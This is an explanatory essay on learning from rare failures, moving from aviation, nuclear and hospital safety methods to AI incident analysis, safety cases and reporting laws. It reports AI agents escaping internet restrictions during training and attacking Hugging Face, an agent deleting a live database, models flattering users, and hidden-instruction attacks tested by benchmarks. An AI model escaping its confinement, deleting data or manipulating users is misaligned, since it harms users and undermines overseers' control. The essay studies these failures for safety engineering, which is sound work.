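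But parts are seldom fully independent. Birds fly in flocks, for example, so the flock that damages one engine may well damage the other. Tests also differ from real use in ways nobody has thought of. Downer argues that the calculations should therefore not be accurate enough to support such claims, yet jetliners are about as reliable as the calculations predict.

His explanation is that regulators really rely on how earlier, very similar aircraft performed. This depends on three conditions.

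The design has to be *stable*. Manufacturers have refined the same basic airframe for almost seventy years, and they put electronic flight controls and composite materials in airliners only after military aircraft had used them for decades. The design also needs a great deal of *service experience*, because the faults that tests miss tend to appear only in rare circumstances. Finally, the industry has to investigate its failures thoroughly and change the design, which Downer calls *recursive practice*. After two De Havilland Comets broke up in 1953 and 1954, investigators found that stress had cracked the fuselage at the corners of the rectangular windows, a problem that pressure tests had missed. Airliners have had rounded windows ever since.

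A lesson about the shape of an aircraft's window corners is useless to somebody designing an aircraft without windows. So when a design changes, some lessons from earlier crashes no longer apply, even if the new design is better in other ways.

Downer's test case is Concorde, the supersonic airliner that entered service in 1976 with a new wing shape, new alloys and a much higher cruising altitude. Only 14 ever carried passengers, and they made about 50,000 flights. None had a fatal crash for 24 years, until one crashed near Paris in July 2000. By the rule of three, the clean record of nearly 50,000 flights before that crash rules out only a rate above about 60 fatal crashes per million flights, which would be unacceptably high for an airliner.

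Downer concludes that Concorde was about ten times less reliable than ordinary jetliners, but one crash is too little evidence to establish that so firmly. It gives an estimate of 20 crashes per million flights, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.5 to 111. That uncertainty supports his larger point that, even after 27 years of service, Concorde had made too few flights for anyone to know how safe it was. He thinks the same is true of nuclear reactors, which are few in number and vary in design.

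### How AI compares

| Condition | Ordinary jetliners | Concorde | AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable design | Small changes to one basic airframe | New wing, alloys and cruising altitude | Frequent replacement, sometimes under the same name |
| Service experience | Thousands of similar aircraft over decades | About 50,000 flights | Enormous use, but only briefly for each version |
| Thorough investigation | Sometimes years of work on one crash | One serious accident to learn from | Mostly by the company concerned, if at all |

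Stable design is the condition that AI meets least well. Large developers release new models every few months, and a model can change while keeping its name. Researchers who tested GPT-4 in March and June 2023 found striking differences in its answers, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. A customer who had learned the faults of the March version would have had to check again in June.

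One analysis used the original prompts to test 20 language models, released between mid-2024 and late 2026, for 50 widely cited quirks that researchers had described between late 2022 and late 2025. Nearly half of the quirks had mostly disappeared, on average about 16 months after publication, according to UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*. The NTSB took 20 months to report on the Tempe crash, so an equally long investigation of a chatbot's behaviour might end after the behaviour had gone.

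Individual quirks varied widely around the 16-month average. Models stopped overcomplicating simple mathematical problems about six weeks after researchers described the habit, but a tendency to describe Black women as resilient lasted more than three years. Three quirks grew stronger, including models' tendency to approve of whatever the user prefers. The average may also be unreliable, because the analysis has not been peer reviewed and it used the published prompts, which developers may have trained their models on. A model trained on those prompts could pass the test and still make the same mistake when the wording changes.

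Many rates of misbehaviour were unchanged in GPT-5.4, which suggests that one model's failures predict the next one's to some extent. But old rates don't help forecast a kind of misbehaviour that the older model never showed.

Models from different companies may also fail in the same ways. The Decoder's *Study warns AI could homogenize human creativity* describes an experiment in which 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time. Nearly all the metaphors were built around either a river or a weaver. Answers from DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o were 81 per cent similar on average, although the two companies work on different continents. The researchers don't know why. Similar metaphors are harmless, and dangerous behaviour may not be shared to the same degree, but a developer who reads about a rival's failure has good reason to test its own models for it.

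AI accumulates service experience faster than any aircraft. If a fault appears once in ten million conversations, a service that handles a billion will produce it about 100 times, perhaps within weeks. This helps with faults that somebody notices at once, but much less with harm that builds up slowly, such as a teenager's growing dependence on a chatbot, because the company may replace the model before anyone recognises the pattern.

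Investigation is weak because companies hold the evidence and frank findings can be used against them in court, as earlier incidents have shown. Companies do learn from what McGregor calls "incident analogues", such as user complaints and bug reports, which carry less legal risk because nobody has labelled them as harm. He suggests that in-house lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without creating a file that increases the company's liability. The company could improve its own product that way, but its competitors would learn nothing.

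When a new model replaces an old one, the setting in which people use it changes least. Replit's agent could delete a live database because of the access it had, and a better model with the same access could do the same. People also stop checking a machine that is nearly always right, as Uber's operator did in Tempe and the lawyer did in Louisiana. A rule about access or human checks can therefore outlast many models, whereas a rule against one model's tendency to flatter users may be out of date before it takes effect. But rules about the setting can also become outdated, because requiring a person to approve every action makes sense when an agent takes ten steps an hour but hardly when it takes ten thousand.

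### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX handled differently from the earlier 737s that airlines had flown for about fifty years, even though it looked like a good example of design stability. The difference came from its larger engines, which were mounted further forward, and Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) because of it. When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and Boeing left it out of the pilots' manual.

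On 28 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. A third pilot, who happened to be travelling in the cockpit, helped the crew work out that they should switch off the motor that moved the tail, and they landed safely. Indonesian investigators later found that the crew's fault report left out some of the most important details, including that they had switched off the motor. The next morning, the same aircraft took off with a different crew and crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

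Before the 737 MAX, the record of past accidents could not have contained an MCAS failure, because no earlier 737 had MCAS. Half a century of service experience applied to most of the aircraft but not to the part that failed. Boeing's engineers could still have followed an older, more general lesson, that a single faulty sensor should not be able to endanger an aircraft. Instead, they assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within seconds.

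After the crash, the missing facts became available. Within ten days the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, ordered airlines to tell pilots how to respond if the tail moved by itself. In an internal analysis that December, the FAA estimated that without a permanent fix the fleet could have about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

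The second crash came on 10 March 2019, 132 days after the first. An Ethiopian Airlines crew switched off the motor, as instructed, but could not move the tail back by hand at the speed they were flying. They switched the motor on again, MCAS pushed the nose down, and all 157 people on board died. Regulators around the world grounded the MAX within days. Before the plane returned to service in the United States in late 2020, Boeing changed MCAS so it compares two sensors and cannot push the nose down repeatedly.

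The first crash quickly led to a rule, but the rule covered only how pilots should respond and left the design unchanged. It again relied on pilots to cope, although the crash had just given people reason to doubt that they would. A correct and timely finding can still fail to prevent the next accident if the people who receive it choose a weak remedy.

Known failures can return in aviation as well. In January 2024 a panel covering an unused door opening blew off a 737 MAX 9 in flight. Downer, in *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, finds the event ominous because simple manufacturing or maintenance errors of this kind now rarely endanger airliners. The knowledge needed to prevent it was decades old, but somebody still had to apply it to every aircraft.

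### Heinrich's triangle

When disasters are rare, one option is to learn from smaller events, which are far more common. The American insurance expert H. W. Heinrich gave the classic argument for this in 1931. He estimated that of every 330 accidents of the same kind, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause a minor one and one causes a major one. People usually draw these numbers as a triangle with the major injury at the top. Heinrich also claimed that all three levels had the same causes, an idea later writers called the *common-cause hypothesis*. If he was right, preventing the small events should prevent the large ones too.

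*The analysis of UK railway accidents and incidents* (Wright, 2002) separates the ratio, which measures only how often each outcome occurs, from the claim about causes. Heinrich based the claim about causes on a review of 50,000 accidents. He appears to have assigned every cause himself, one per accident, with no check on whether another person would have agreed.

The ratios vary a great deal. Frank Bird studied about 1.75 million accident reports from 297 companies and found 1 serious injury for every 10 minor injuries, 30 cases of property damage and 600 incidents without visible loss. German records suggested 70,000 near accidents for each death. Wright also cites Groeneweg's review of oil industry figures, where the correlation between deaths and injuries that kept people off work was 0.66. These injuries therefore account for less than half of the variation in deaths (0.66² ≈ 0.44).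 For milder injuries, the correlation with deaths was 0.47.

The 1980 edition of Heinrich's book, which two co-authors revised after his death, rejected the common-cause hypothesis. It reported that handling materials caused 25 per cent of temporary disabilities but only 6 per cent of deaths and permanent total disabilities. Electricity caused 13 per cent of deaths and permanent total disabilities but almost no temporary ones. A factory could therefore cut its injury count considerably by teaching people to lift boxes properly, without making its wiring any safer.

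On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's Texas City oil refinery overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid escaped through an old vent stack and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring about 180. The US Chemical Safety Board found that managers had treated the refinery's low rate of personal injuries as a sign that it was safe. That rate mostly reflected falls, cuts and similar accidents, and contained hardly any information about what engineers call process safety, such as whether gauges worked or the vent stack was safe.

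Better warnings were available. The liquid in the tower had risen too high during most of the unit's recent start-ups, and the same stack had released flammable vapour several times in the previous decade. The Board found that BP had not properly investigated these events. They were small events too, but they came from the process that eventually exploded, whereas a worker's twisted ankle did not. (The reactor at Moerdijk, nine years later, also exploded during a restart.)

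Wright's own test compares events from the same activity, using 240 incidents from one British railway company. She sorted them into three groups (deaths or injuries, damage, and near misses) and assigned them 750 contributing factors of 21 types. Only three types differed significantly by severity: errors by people who lacked the necessary knowledge, poor training, and poor procedures. She calls this "qualified support" for the hypothesis.

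With 750 factors spread over 21 types and three levels, each group has about 12 on average, so the test could easily miss a real difference. Some of the near misses came from voluntary reports by drivers, while managers investigated the accidents, and drivers and managers may have looked for different things. The three exceptions are also important because they involve training and procedures, which safety standards usually try to change.

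Later work on railways is consistent with the thesis. *Near Miss Versus Accident Causation in the UK Rail Industry* (Wright and van der Schaaf, 2005) also compared causes at one British company. *Predicting the causes of SPAD incidents* (Wright, Dabekaussen and van der Schaaf, 2007) examined Dutch cases of trains passing a stop signal and reports the same pattern of causes in the accidents and the near misses. One would most expect this result for events of this kind, because a driver who misses a red signal does so for the same reasons whether or not another train is on the track ahead.

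The hypothesis therefore seems reasonable within one failure mode and unreliable across different ones. A case where an AI agent nearly deletes a database is good evidence about cases where agents do delete one. But a fall in rude or inaccurate chatbot replies would be poor evidence that the same company's agents had become less likely to break into somebody's computer. Using the total number of AI incidents to measure catastrophic risk repeats the mistake that BP's managers made.

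### Accident precursors at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) learns from small events at reactors by grading them on how likely they were to lead to core damage. After an event such as a pump failure, its analysts estimate this probability with a model of the plant that shows which further failures would have been needed to damage the core. They call the event a *precursor* if the probability is at least one in a million, and a *significant precursor* if it is at least one in 1,000.

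Adding up these probabilities gives the number of accidents that one would have expected:

$$\text{expected accidents}=p_1+p_2+\dots+p_n$$

Suppose that 100 reactors run for ten years without an accident but have 40 precursors, each with a 1 in 2,000 chance of leading to an accident. Someone who counted only accidents would estimate the risk at zero, but adding the precursors' probabilities gives 40/2,000 = 0.02 expected accidents in 1,000 reactor-years, or one in 50,000 reactor-years. A regulator can use that estimate to justify a rule before anybody has been hurt.

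The programme began after a nuclear accident that repeated an earlier near miss. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Misled by their instruments, the operators cut back the emergency cooling water. The core was unharmed because the reactor was running at low power and someone closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes. An engineer at the manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, warned his colleagues that the same mistake could uncover the core of another reactor, but the company did not send operators new instructions. In March 1979, a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators there also cut back the cooling water, and about half of the core melted.

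In March 2002, workers making repairs at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant found that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. Nobody was hurt and no radiation escaped. But the NRC's analysts later put the chance of core damage at about 6 in 1,000, high enough to make the event a significant precursor.

The weakness of this method is that its risk estimate excludes any route to disaster missing from the model. Nuclear engineers have drawings of every pipe and decades of data on how often valves stick. Nobody has a comparable model of how a language model could go wrong. For most AI near misses, any estimate of the probability of disaster would be a personal judgement, and two analysts could easily differ by a factor of 100.

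### Learning from one event, or none

In *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (1991), James March, Lee Sproull and Michal Tamuz considered how organisations can learn from hardly any events. One of their answers is to record many aspects of each event besides its outcome, and to ask people with different interests to interpret it. A single crash then provides information about training, maintenance, design and management.

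They also recommend that organisations study events that almost happened, such as a collision that two pilots narrowly avoided, and entirely hypothetical ones, because they see what actually occurred as only one of many possible histories. Near-miss reporting schemes are based on this reasoning, and NRC analysts do much the same when they calculate what a failed pump could have led to.

People can read a near miss in two ways. When two aircraft almost collide, the event shows that a collision is possible, but also that the pilots managed to avoid one. March and his colleagues warn that people often cannot tell from the evidence alone which reading is right. Before the Tempe crash, Uber's managers had caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones. They could take this as proof that their checks worked, or as a sign that many more operators were doing it unseen. People in an organisation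 can also agree on an explanation of an event for years and be wrong.

Investigators can rerun an AI agent, so they can test how an incident might have gone differently more easily than an airline can. Suppose somebody stops an agent just before it deletes a customer's files. Investigators could let the agent continue without the interruption 1,000 times in a closed test environment. If it deletes the files in 30 of those runs and stops by itself in the rest, the near miss had about a 3 per cent chance of ending in harm. The investigators can observe this figure directly, whereas a nuclear engineer has to derive it from a model of the plant. This works only if the agent behaves in the test as it would have with real files.

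## Which methods look for failures nobody has recorded?

Investigators can rerun a near miss only after it has happened, but engineers can also work out from a system's design how it might cause harm before anybody has used it.

Suppose an online shop plans to let an AI agent issue refunds. The agent reads a customer's message, looks up the order, checks the request against the shop's refund policy and tells a payment service to send the money. It can pay up to £200 by itself, and larger requests go to two employees. To prevent fraud, the finance department's software lowers this limit when total refunds rise unusually fast.

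### Failure mode and effects analysis

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team goes through a process step by step and lists the ways each step could go wrong, with the likely causes and effects. The team scores each failure mode from 1 to 10 for severity (*S*), how often it is likely to occur (*O*) and how hard it would be to detect in time (*D*), then multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number. The scores in this table are invented for the refund agent.

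| Step | Failure mode | Effect | *S* | *O* | *D* | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the message | The agent takes a question for a refund request | Unwanted refund | 2 | 5 | 3 | 30 |
| Look up the order | It opens another customer's order | Breach of privacy | 8 | 2 | 4 | 64 |
| Check the policy | It uses an old version | Customer wrongly refused | 5 | 3 | 6 | 90 |
| Send the money | The payment service's confirmation gets lost, so the agent pays again | Customer receives two refunds | 4 | 5 | 8 | 160 |

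The double refund ranks highest, and an AI incident database would be very unlikely to include it, because few customers complain about receiving too much money and no newspaper would report it. The shop can prevent it by giving each refund a unique number, so that the payment service ignores a repeated request.

The priority numbers are easy to misread because a less severe failure can score higher than a more severe one. In *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, Gilmore and Rowbottom (2021) applied FMEA to lung radiotherapy at a British hospital. Coaching a patient's breathing unnecessarily got the highest score, 5 × 8 × 10 = 400, while treating the wrong patient scored 10 × 2 × 2 = 40. They therefore also tried ranking by severity first, which put treating the wrong patient near the top. In the refund table, the same change would move the privacy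 breach from third place to first.

The scores are also subjective. For half of the 34 failure modes on the hospital's first list, team members differed by more than five points on at least one score and had to settle on a score at a meeting. The exercise took about 30 hours of staff time. Gilmore and Rowbottom mention another radiotherapy team that spent 258 hours and found 409 failure modes, so the length of the list depends partly on how long people spend looking.

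### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

Leveson's System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is the forward-looking counterpart of CAST, her method for analysing accidents. An FMEA team mostly looks for steps that fail, while an STPA team also looks for harm that arises when every part works as its designers intended.

The team first decides which losses it wants to prevent. For the shop, one loss is that customers don't get money they are owed. The team then identifies hazards, which *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) defines as states of the system that lead to a loss under the worst outside conditions. One hazard is that genuine refund requests go unpaid for weeks. The team inverts this hazard to get a constraint: the shop must pay genuine requests promptly. Another constraint covers what should happen if the hazard occurs anyway. For example, a manager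 must receive an alert if a request is still unpaid after five days.

Next, the team draws the control structure, as in CAST.

| Controller | Action | Information it receives |
|---|---|---|
| Finance software | Raises or lowers the agent's limit | Total refunds per day |
| Agent | Pays, refuses or passes on a request | The message, the order and the payment service's reply |
| Employees | Approve or reject larger requests | The agent's summary |

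The team looks for circumstances in which each action would be unsafe. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) lists the possibilities for systems that use machine learning: the action may be missing, incorrect, badly timed, out of sequence, too long or too short. Using this list, the team finds that the finance software might lower the agent's limit when the requests are genuine.

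Finally, the team works out how that could happen. Suppose a supplier delivers a batch of kettles with faulty wiring, and hundreds of customers ask for refunds in the same week. The finance software receives only the daily total, which would look the same in a wave of fraud, so it cuts the limit from £200 to £20. Nearly every request now goes to the two employees, who can't keep up. Customers wait weeks for their money, and some keep using a dangerous kettle because they can't afford another.

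Nothing in this scenario has broken. Each customer would see only a slow refund and have no reason to suspect an AI system, so the case would probably never reach an incident database. An FMEA team might list "refund arrives late", but it would have less reason to trace the delay to a fraud control that was working properly. One remedy is to send the finance software the reason for each refund as well as the total.

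STPA takes a lot of work. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) estimates that a small system with five components and 20 control actions can produce 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios. Some researchers therefore want language models to do the repetitive parts, which adds another system that can fail. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes an STPA of such a tool. The hazards it found included an unlogged model call, a report issued with unresolved errors, and a doctored system description that steered the analysis. An ordinary STPA would have missed these because the analysis tool isn't part of the system under study. It would also miss hazards from anything else the team leaves out of the control structure.

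Once the team has a constraint, software can sometimes enforce it. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) proposes combining STPA with information flow control, which restricts where data from each source may go. The shop could block any refund to an account number that came from a customer's message instead of the order record, even if somebody tricked the agent into attempting the payment.

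### Unknown hazardous scenarios

The International Organization for Standardization published ISO 21448, a standard for carmakers, in 2022. It covers the "safety of the intended functionality", which means the safety of systems that work as designed but whose design can't handle some situation. (Another standard, ISO 26262, covers electronic faults.) Uber's car in Tempe had the kind of weakness ISO 21448 covers, because its sensors detected Elaine Herzberg but its software did not account for a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk.

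ISO 21448 divides driving scenarios into four groups, according to whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. The examples in the table are illustrative.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | A pedestrian waits at a crosswalk | Low sun blinds the camera |
| **Unknown** | An odd road sign that the car happens to handle well | A combination of conditions that nobody has thought of, in which the car fails to brake |

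Developers can deal with a known hazardous scenario by changing the car's design or restricting where it drives. They can look for unknown scenarios by driving long distances, varying conditions in simulation and monitoring cars after sale. Once they find one, they can deal with it in the same way. Nobody can show that no unknown scenarios are left, so the goal is to make the remaining risk acceptably small.

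Developers could use the missing-mass estimate from code-breaking and ecology to decide when to stop testing. If five kinds of hazardous scenario each came up only once in 10,000 varied test drives, the chance that the next drive reveals a new kind is roughly 5 in 10,000. This estimate applies only to conditions like those tested, so if all the drives were in Arizona, it doesn't cover driving in snow.

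Monitoring after sale has gaps too, because automated monitors mostly detect what engineers have programmed them to detect. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents. Besides using alarms, the shop could have an employee read a random sample of refund conversations, including ones where nobody had complained.

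### Safety cases

The methods so far give a developer a list of dangers. The developer can then argue that it has dealt with them in a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The developer usually breaks a broad claim into narrower ones and supports each with evidence. For the refund agent, one narrow claim could be that a product recall won't leave customers waiting for weeks, and the evidence could be a trial with 5,000 simulated refund requests.

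A regulator who writes rules from incidents may need evidence of past harm before demanding a change. A compulsory safety case shifts the burden of proof to the developer, who has to provide evidence of safety first and can't rely on a short record without accidents.

OpenAI has proposed safety cases for training as well as deployment. In July 2026 its agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and in September another agent got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions during training and queried a public chatbot. Any repairs OpenAI made after the first incident did not block the route the agent took in the second. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. (In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and learns from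 its scores.) OpenAI treats full safety cases as a longer-term aim, because new and complex behaviour at each level of capability makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by the Chinese journalist Bu Shuqing (卜淑情), describes how the process would work. The company must document how it trains the model to behave well, confines it and monitors it. Someone from another team then looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissent, and the training team has to respond. A senior research manager, the head of safety and the chief scientist review the case, and any one of them can stop the run. Training also pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time.

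The dissent is the most useful part of the plan for finding unseen failure modes, because it makes somebody responsible for thinking of dangers that the training team missed. But a person at the same company, with the same training and incentives, may overlook the same dangers. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thinks the plan would be far better than current practice but wouldn't amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries about the "enumeration pattern", which presumably means listing risks and treating the list as complete. He would also count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it, which would bring near misses into the company's records.

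By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the company's new processes. OpenAI also says it continuously directs teams of its strongest models to try to escape their confinement, reach the internet or contact agents they should be isolated from. This could reveal routes nobody has used in a real incident, but only ones those models can find.

In industries such as nuclear power, a regulator normally reads the safety case and can reject it, whereas at OpenAI the people with a veto work for the company. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports a broader proposal from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, under which every company would show that it had adequate safeguards before its models passed an agreed level of capability. The proposal leaves open how anyone would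 enforce this and what role governments might play.

### The biases of foresight

People who try to foresee failures also tend to look in some places more than others. For example, InjecAgent, a set of tests for AI agents, pairs each of 17 tools that an agent might use with each of 62 attacks, for a total of 1,054 cases. In every case, an attacker has hidden an instruction in material that the agent reads, much as in the EchoLeak attack on Microsoft's Copilot.

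Kumar and colleagues compared the InjecAgent cases with their Agent Incident Registry (AIR), which sorts records into 12 "surfaces", the kinds of product or component involved. They mapped 434 cases to workplace assistants, 434 to web-browsing agents and 186 to coding agents. They mapped none to the other nine surfaces, which include consumer chatbots and groups of agents working together. Others might map the cases differently.

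None of InjecAgent's 1,054 cases tests for failures that happen without an attacker, so an agent could pass them all and still pay a customer twice. AIR has 92 records of such failures, including destructive commands and posts that nobody had asked for. Of these, 87 involved real harm, which is nearly half of the 184 records of real harm in AIR.

InjecAgent tests one kind of attack by design, so a good score isn't evidence of safety in general. Other well-known tests have a similar focus. According to Kumar and colleagues, AgentDojo's 629 security cases also involve attackers, and AgentHarm tests whether agents refuse harmful requests. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* observes that most research on information flow control for agents also concentrates on hidden instructions. To find failures that don't involve an attacker, Kumar and colleagues suggest changing an agent's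 workload, permissions or chances of recovery. For the refund agent, testers could deliberately lose some payment confirmations.

Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, looked for blind spots on a larger scale. They collected 461,181 model cards, the pages on which developers describe their models, from Hugging Face in July 2024. Only 64,116 had a section on risks, and 52,983 of those sections contained only the unfilled standard template. About 2 per cent of all the cards described an actual risk.

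They then used a language model to sort the developers' 37,401 mentions of risk by type. They compared these with 967 risks from academic and industry frameworks and with the 869 incidents in the AIID in January 2025.

| Type of risk | Developers | Researchers | AIID incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
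| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Developers' mentions of risk mostly concerned bias and toxic content (44 per cent) or technical limitations (37 per cent). These two types also account for about half of the incidents, so the developers' concerns were relevant. But they gave malicious use far less attention than its share of incidents would suggest, especially fraud and manipulation, which alone make up 15 per cent. Some of their relevant warnings were too vague to act on. In one card, the developers warned only that a video model "outputs realistic faces", which could refer to a deepfake scam or many other things.

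Rao and colleagues interpret the gap on malicious use as an oversight by experts. When researchers list more socioeconomic harm than the AIID does, Rao and colleagues credit them with foresight, because slow harm rarely makes the news. Both interpretations are plausible, but the percentages aren't enough to confirm either. Deepfakes may be overrepresented in the AIID, and if so, developers have overlooked less than the table suggests. The developers' figures also include copied text, so a warning from one popular model is counted again each time another developer reuses it.

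### Comparing forecasts with incident reports

Hospitals have tested foresight more directly by comparing the failure modes on a team's FMEA list with the incidents that staff reported before or after the list was made. Gilmore and Rowbottom made this comparison, as did Kornek, Lotter and colleagues (2024) in a 15-month German study of radiotherapy, *Improving the safety of radiotherapy treatment processes via incident‐driven FMEA feedback loops*. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* makes the same comparison for two antibiotics.

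| Study | Relevant incident reports | Reports of a kind the team had foreseen |
|---|---|---|
| Kornek and colleagues | 133 | 91 (68%) |
| Gilmore and Rowbottom | 38 | 25 (66%) |
| *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* | 22 | 13 (59%) |

In all three studies, the teams had foreseen roughly two-thirds of the reported incidents. The shares may be similar partly by luck, since two of the samples are small and a team with broad categories will match more incidents. Staff at the German hospital reported incidents by either pressing a button for a foreseen failure mode or opening a new issue, and this setup may have encouraged them to choose a foreseen one.

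The British teams often failed to foresee delays and omissions. Of the 13 incidents that Gilmore and Rowbottom's team had not foreseen, 11 involved delays, appointment times or scans that should have happened and didn't. Of the nine that the antibiotics teams missed, seven were omitted doses. People seem to find it harder to imagine an action being left out than being done wrong. An STPA team has to consider missing and late actions explicitly, so it might have caught more of these, but the studies didn't test that.

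The incident reports had gaps as well. Kornek and colleagues began with 23 foreseen failure modes, and staff reported only 11 of them. The researchers identified 16 more from the 42 reports that didn't match any of the 23. In one of these new modes, an experimental AI model could mark healthy tissue as a tumour. The 16 had priority numbers similar to those of the original 23, so the first analysis had missed more than minor problems.

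The two lists can also provide a rough estimate of what both missed, using the capture-recapture formula. The team foresaw 23 failure modes, the reports revealed 11 + 16 = 27, and 11 were on both lists:

$$\hat N=\frac{23\times 27}{11}\approx 56$$

The two lists together contain 39 distinct failure modes, so about 17 would be missing from both. The true number missing is probably higher, because people tend to foresee the kinds of failure they have already seen, which inflates the overlap between the lists.

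### Using each to check the other

Kornek and colleagues used both lists continuously. When a report didn't match any foreseen failure mode, a safety officer worked out which failures could have caused the incident, a wider team reviewed them, and the hospital added them to the list of foreseen failures. When staff reported a foreseen failure more often than expected, the hospital could raise that failure's frequency score, using a statistical test devised by Abraham Wald. It never lowered a score on the grounds that reports were rare, since staff might not have reported the failures. In 15 months, the hospital had enough evidence to raise one of the 23 scores.

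The shop could do the same for its refund agent. When the team learns of an incident elsewhere, such as the Replit deletion, it can check whether its own analysis covers an agent having access it doesn't need. If not, the team should find out why, because the cause, such as a controller missing from the diagram, may have led it to miss other hazards too.

A foreseen hazard with no recorded incidents needs a different check. It may never have occurred, a safeguard may have stopped it every time, or nobody may have noticed it. The shop can search its accounts for orders with two refunds. If it finds none among 100,000 refunds, the rule of three puts the rate below about 3 in 100,000, assuming the accounts would show every case. The kettle scenario is too rare for this, so the shop would have to simulate a recall on a copy of its system.

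Developers can also consult past incidents while they plan. Rao and colleagues describe two tools for this: FarSight, which shows developers news stories about related incidents, and RiskRAG, which draws on the AIID and other developers' model cards. These could remind developers about fraud, but they also pass on the gaps in the news. A team would do better to write its own list of possible failures first and consult the database afterwards. If it starts from the database, a match between the two lists is poor evidence that the team has thought of everything.

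Kumar and colleagues intend AIR to be used for a similar check on tests. A developer can label each test by surface and trigger, then see which recorded kinds of failure have no test. They warn developers against setting priorities by the number of records of each kind.

Outsiders would find this harder than the German hospital did, because the hospital used one list of failure modes for both its forecasts and its reports. In AI, the categories used to forecast risks don't match incident records, and Sidhu and colleagues consider this an open problem. Developers also keep most of their hazard analyses private, so an outsider who reads about an incident usually can't tell whether the developer had foreseen the danger and accepted it or had never thought of it.

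## Do mandatory reporting laws close the gap?

Legislators have begun to require companies to report some AI failures, including ones that no journalist has heard of. The European Union, California and New York have each passed such a law. Mengesha and colleagues found no other jurisdiction with an AI-specific duty of this kind as of May 2026. (Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim, in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, also count China, whose 2023 rules make generative AI companies report illegal content to the government.)

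### What the laws require

The EU's AI Act contains two reporting duties. Article 73 applies to companies that provide high-risk AI systems, meaning those used for sensitive purposes such as hiring and credit scoring, or as safety components of products such as medical devices. Article 55 applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

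Both duties concern a "serious incident", which is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

California's SB 53 applies to frontier developers, companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must report a "critical safety incident", and Sidhu and colleagues set out its four kinds:

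- somebody steals, changes or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and this results in death or injury
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a "catastrophic risk" turns into harm, where the law means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour

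New York's RAISE Act adopted California's definition in its final form.

| | EU, Article 73 | EU, Article 55 | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers of high-risk systems | Providers of models with systemic risk | Frontier developers | Frontier developers |
| Deadline | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | "Without undue delay" | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
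| Who receives the report | National authorities, or the EU's AI Office for some systems | AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services |
| Publication | No duty to publish | No duty to publish | Anonymised yearly summary from 2027 | No duty to publish reports |
| Start date | 2 August 2026, with little to apply to yet | 2 August 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

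A voluntary code of practice supplies the reporting deadlines missing from Article 55. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a company has two days to report harm to critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 days for most other harm. The company then sends updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

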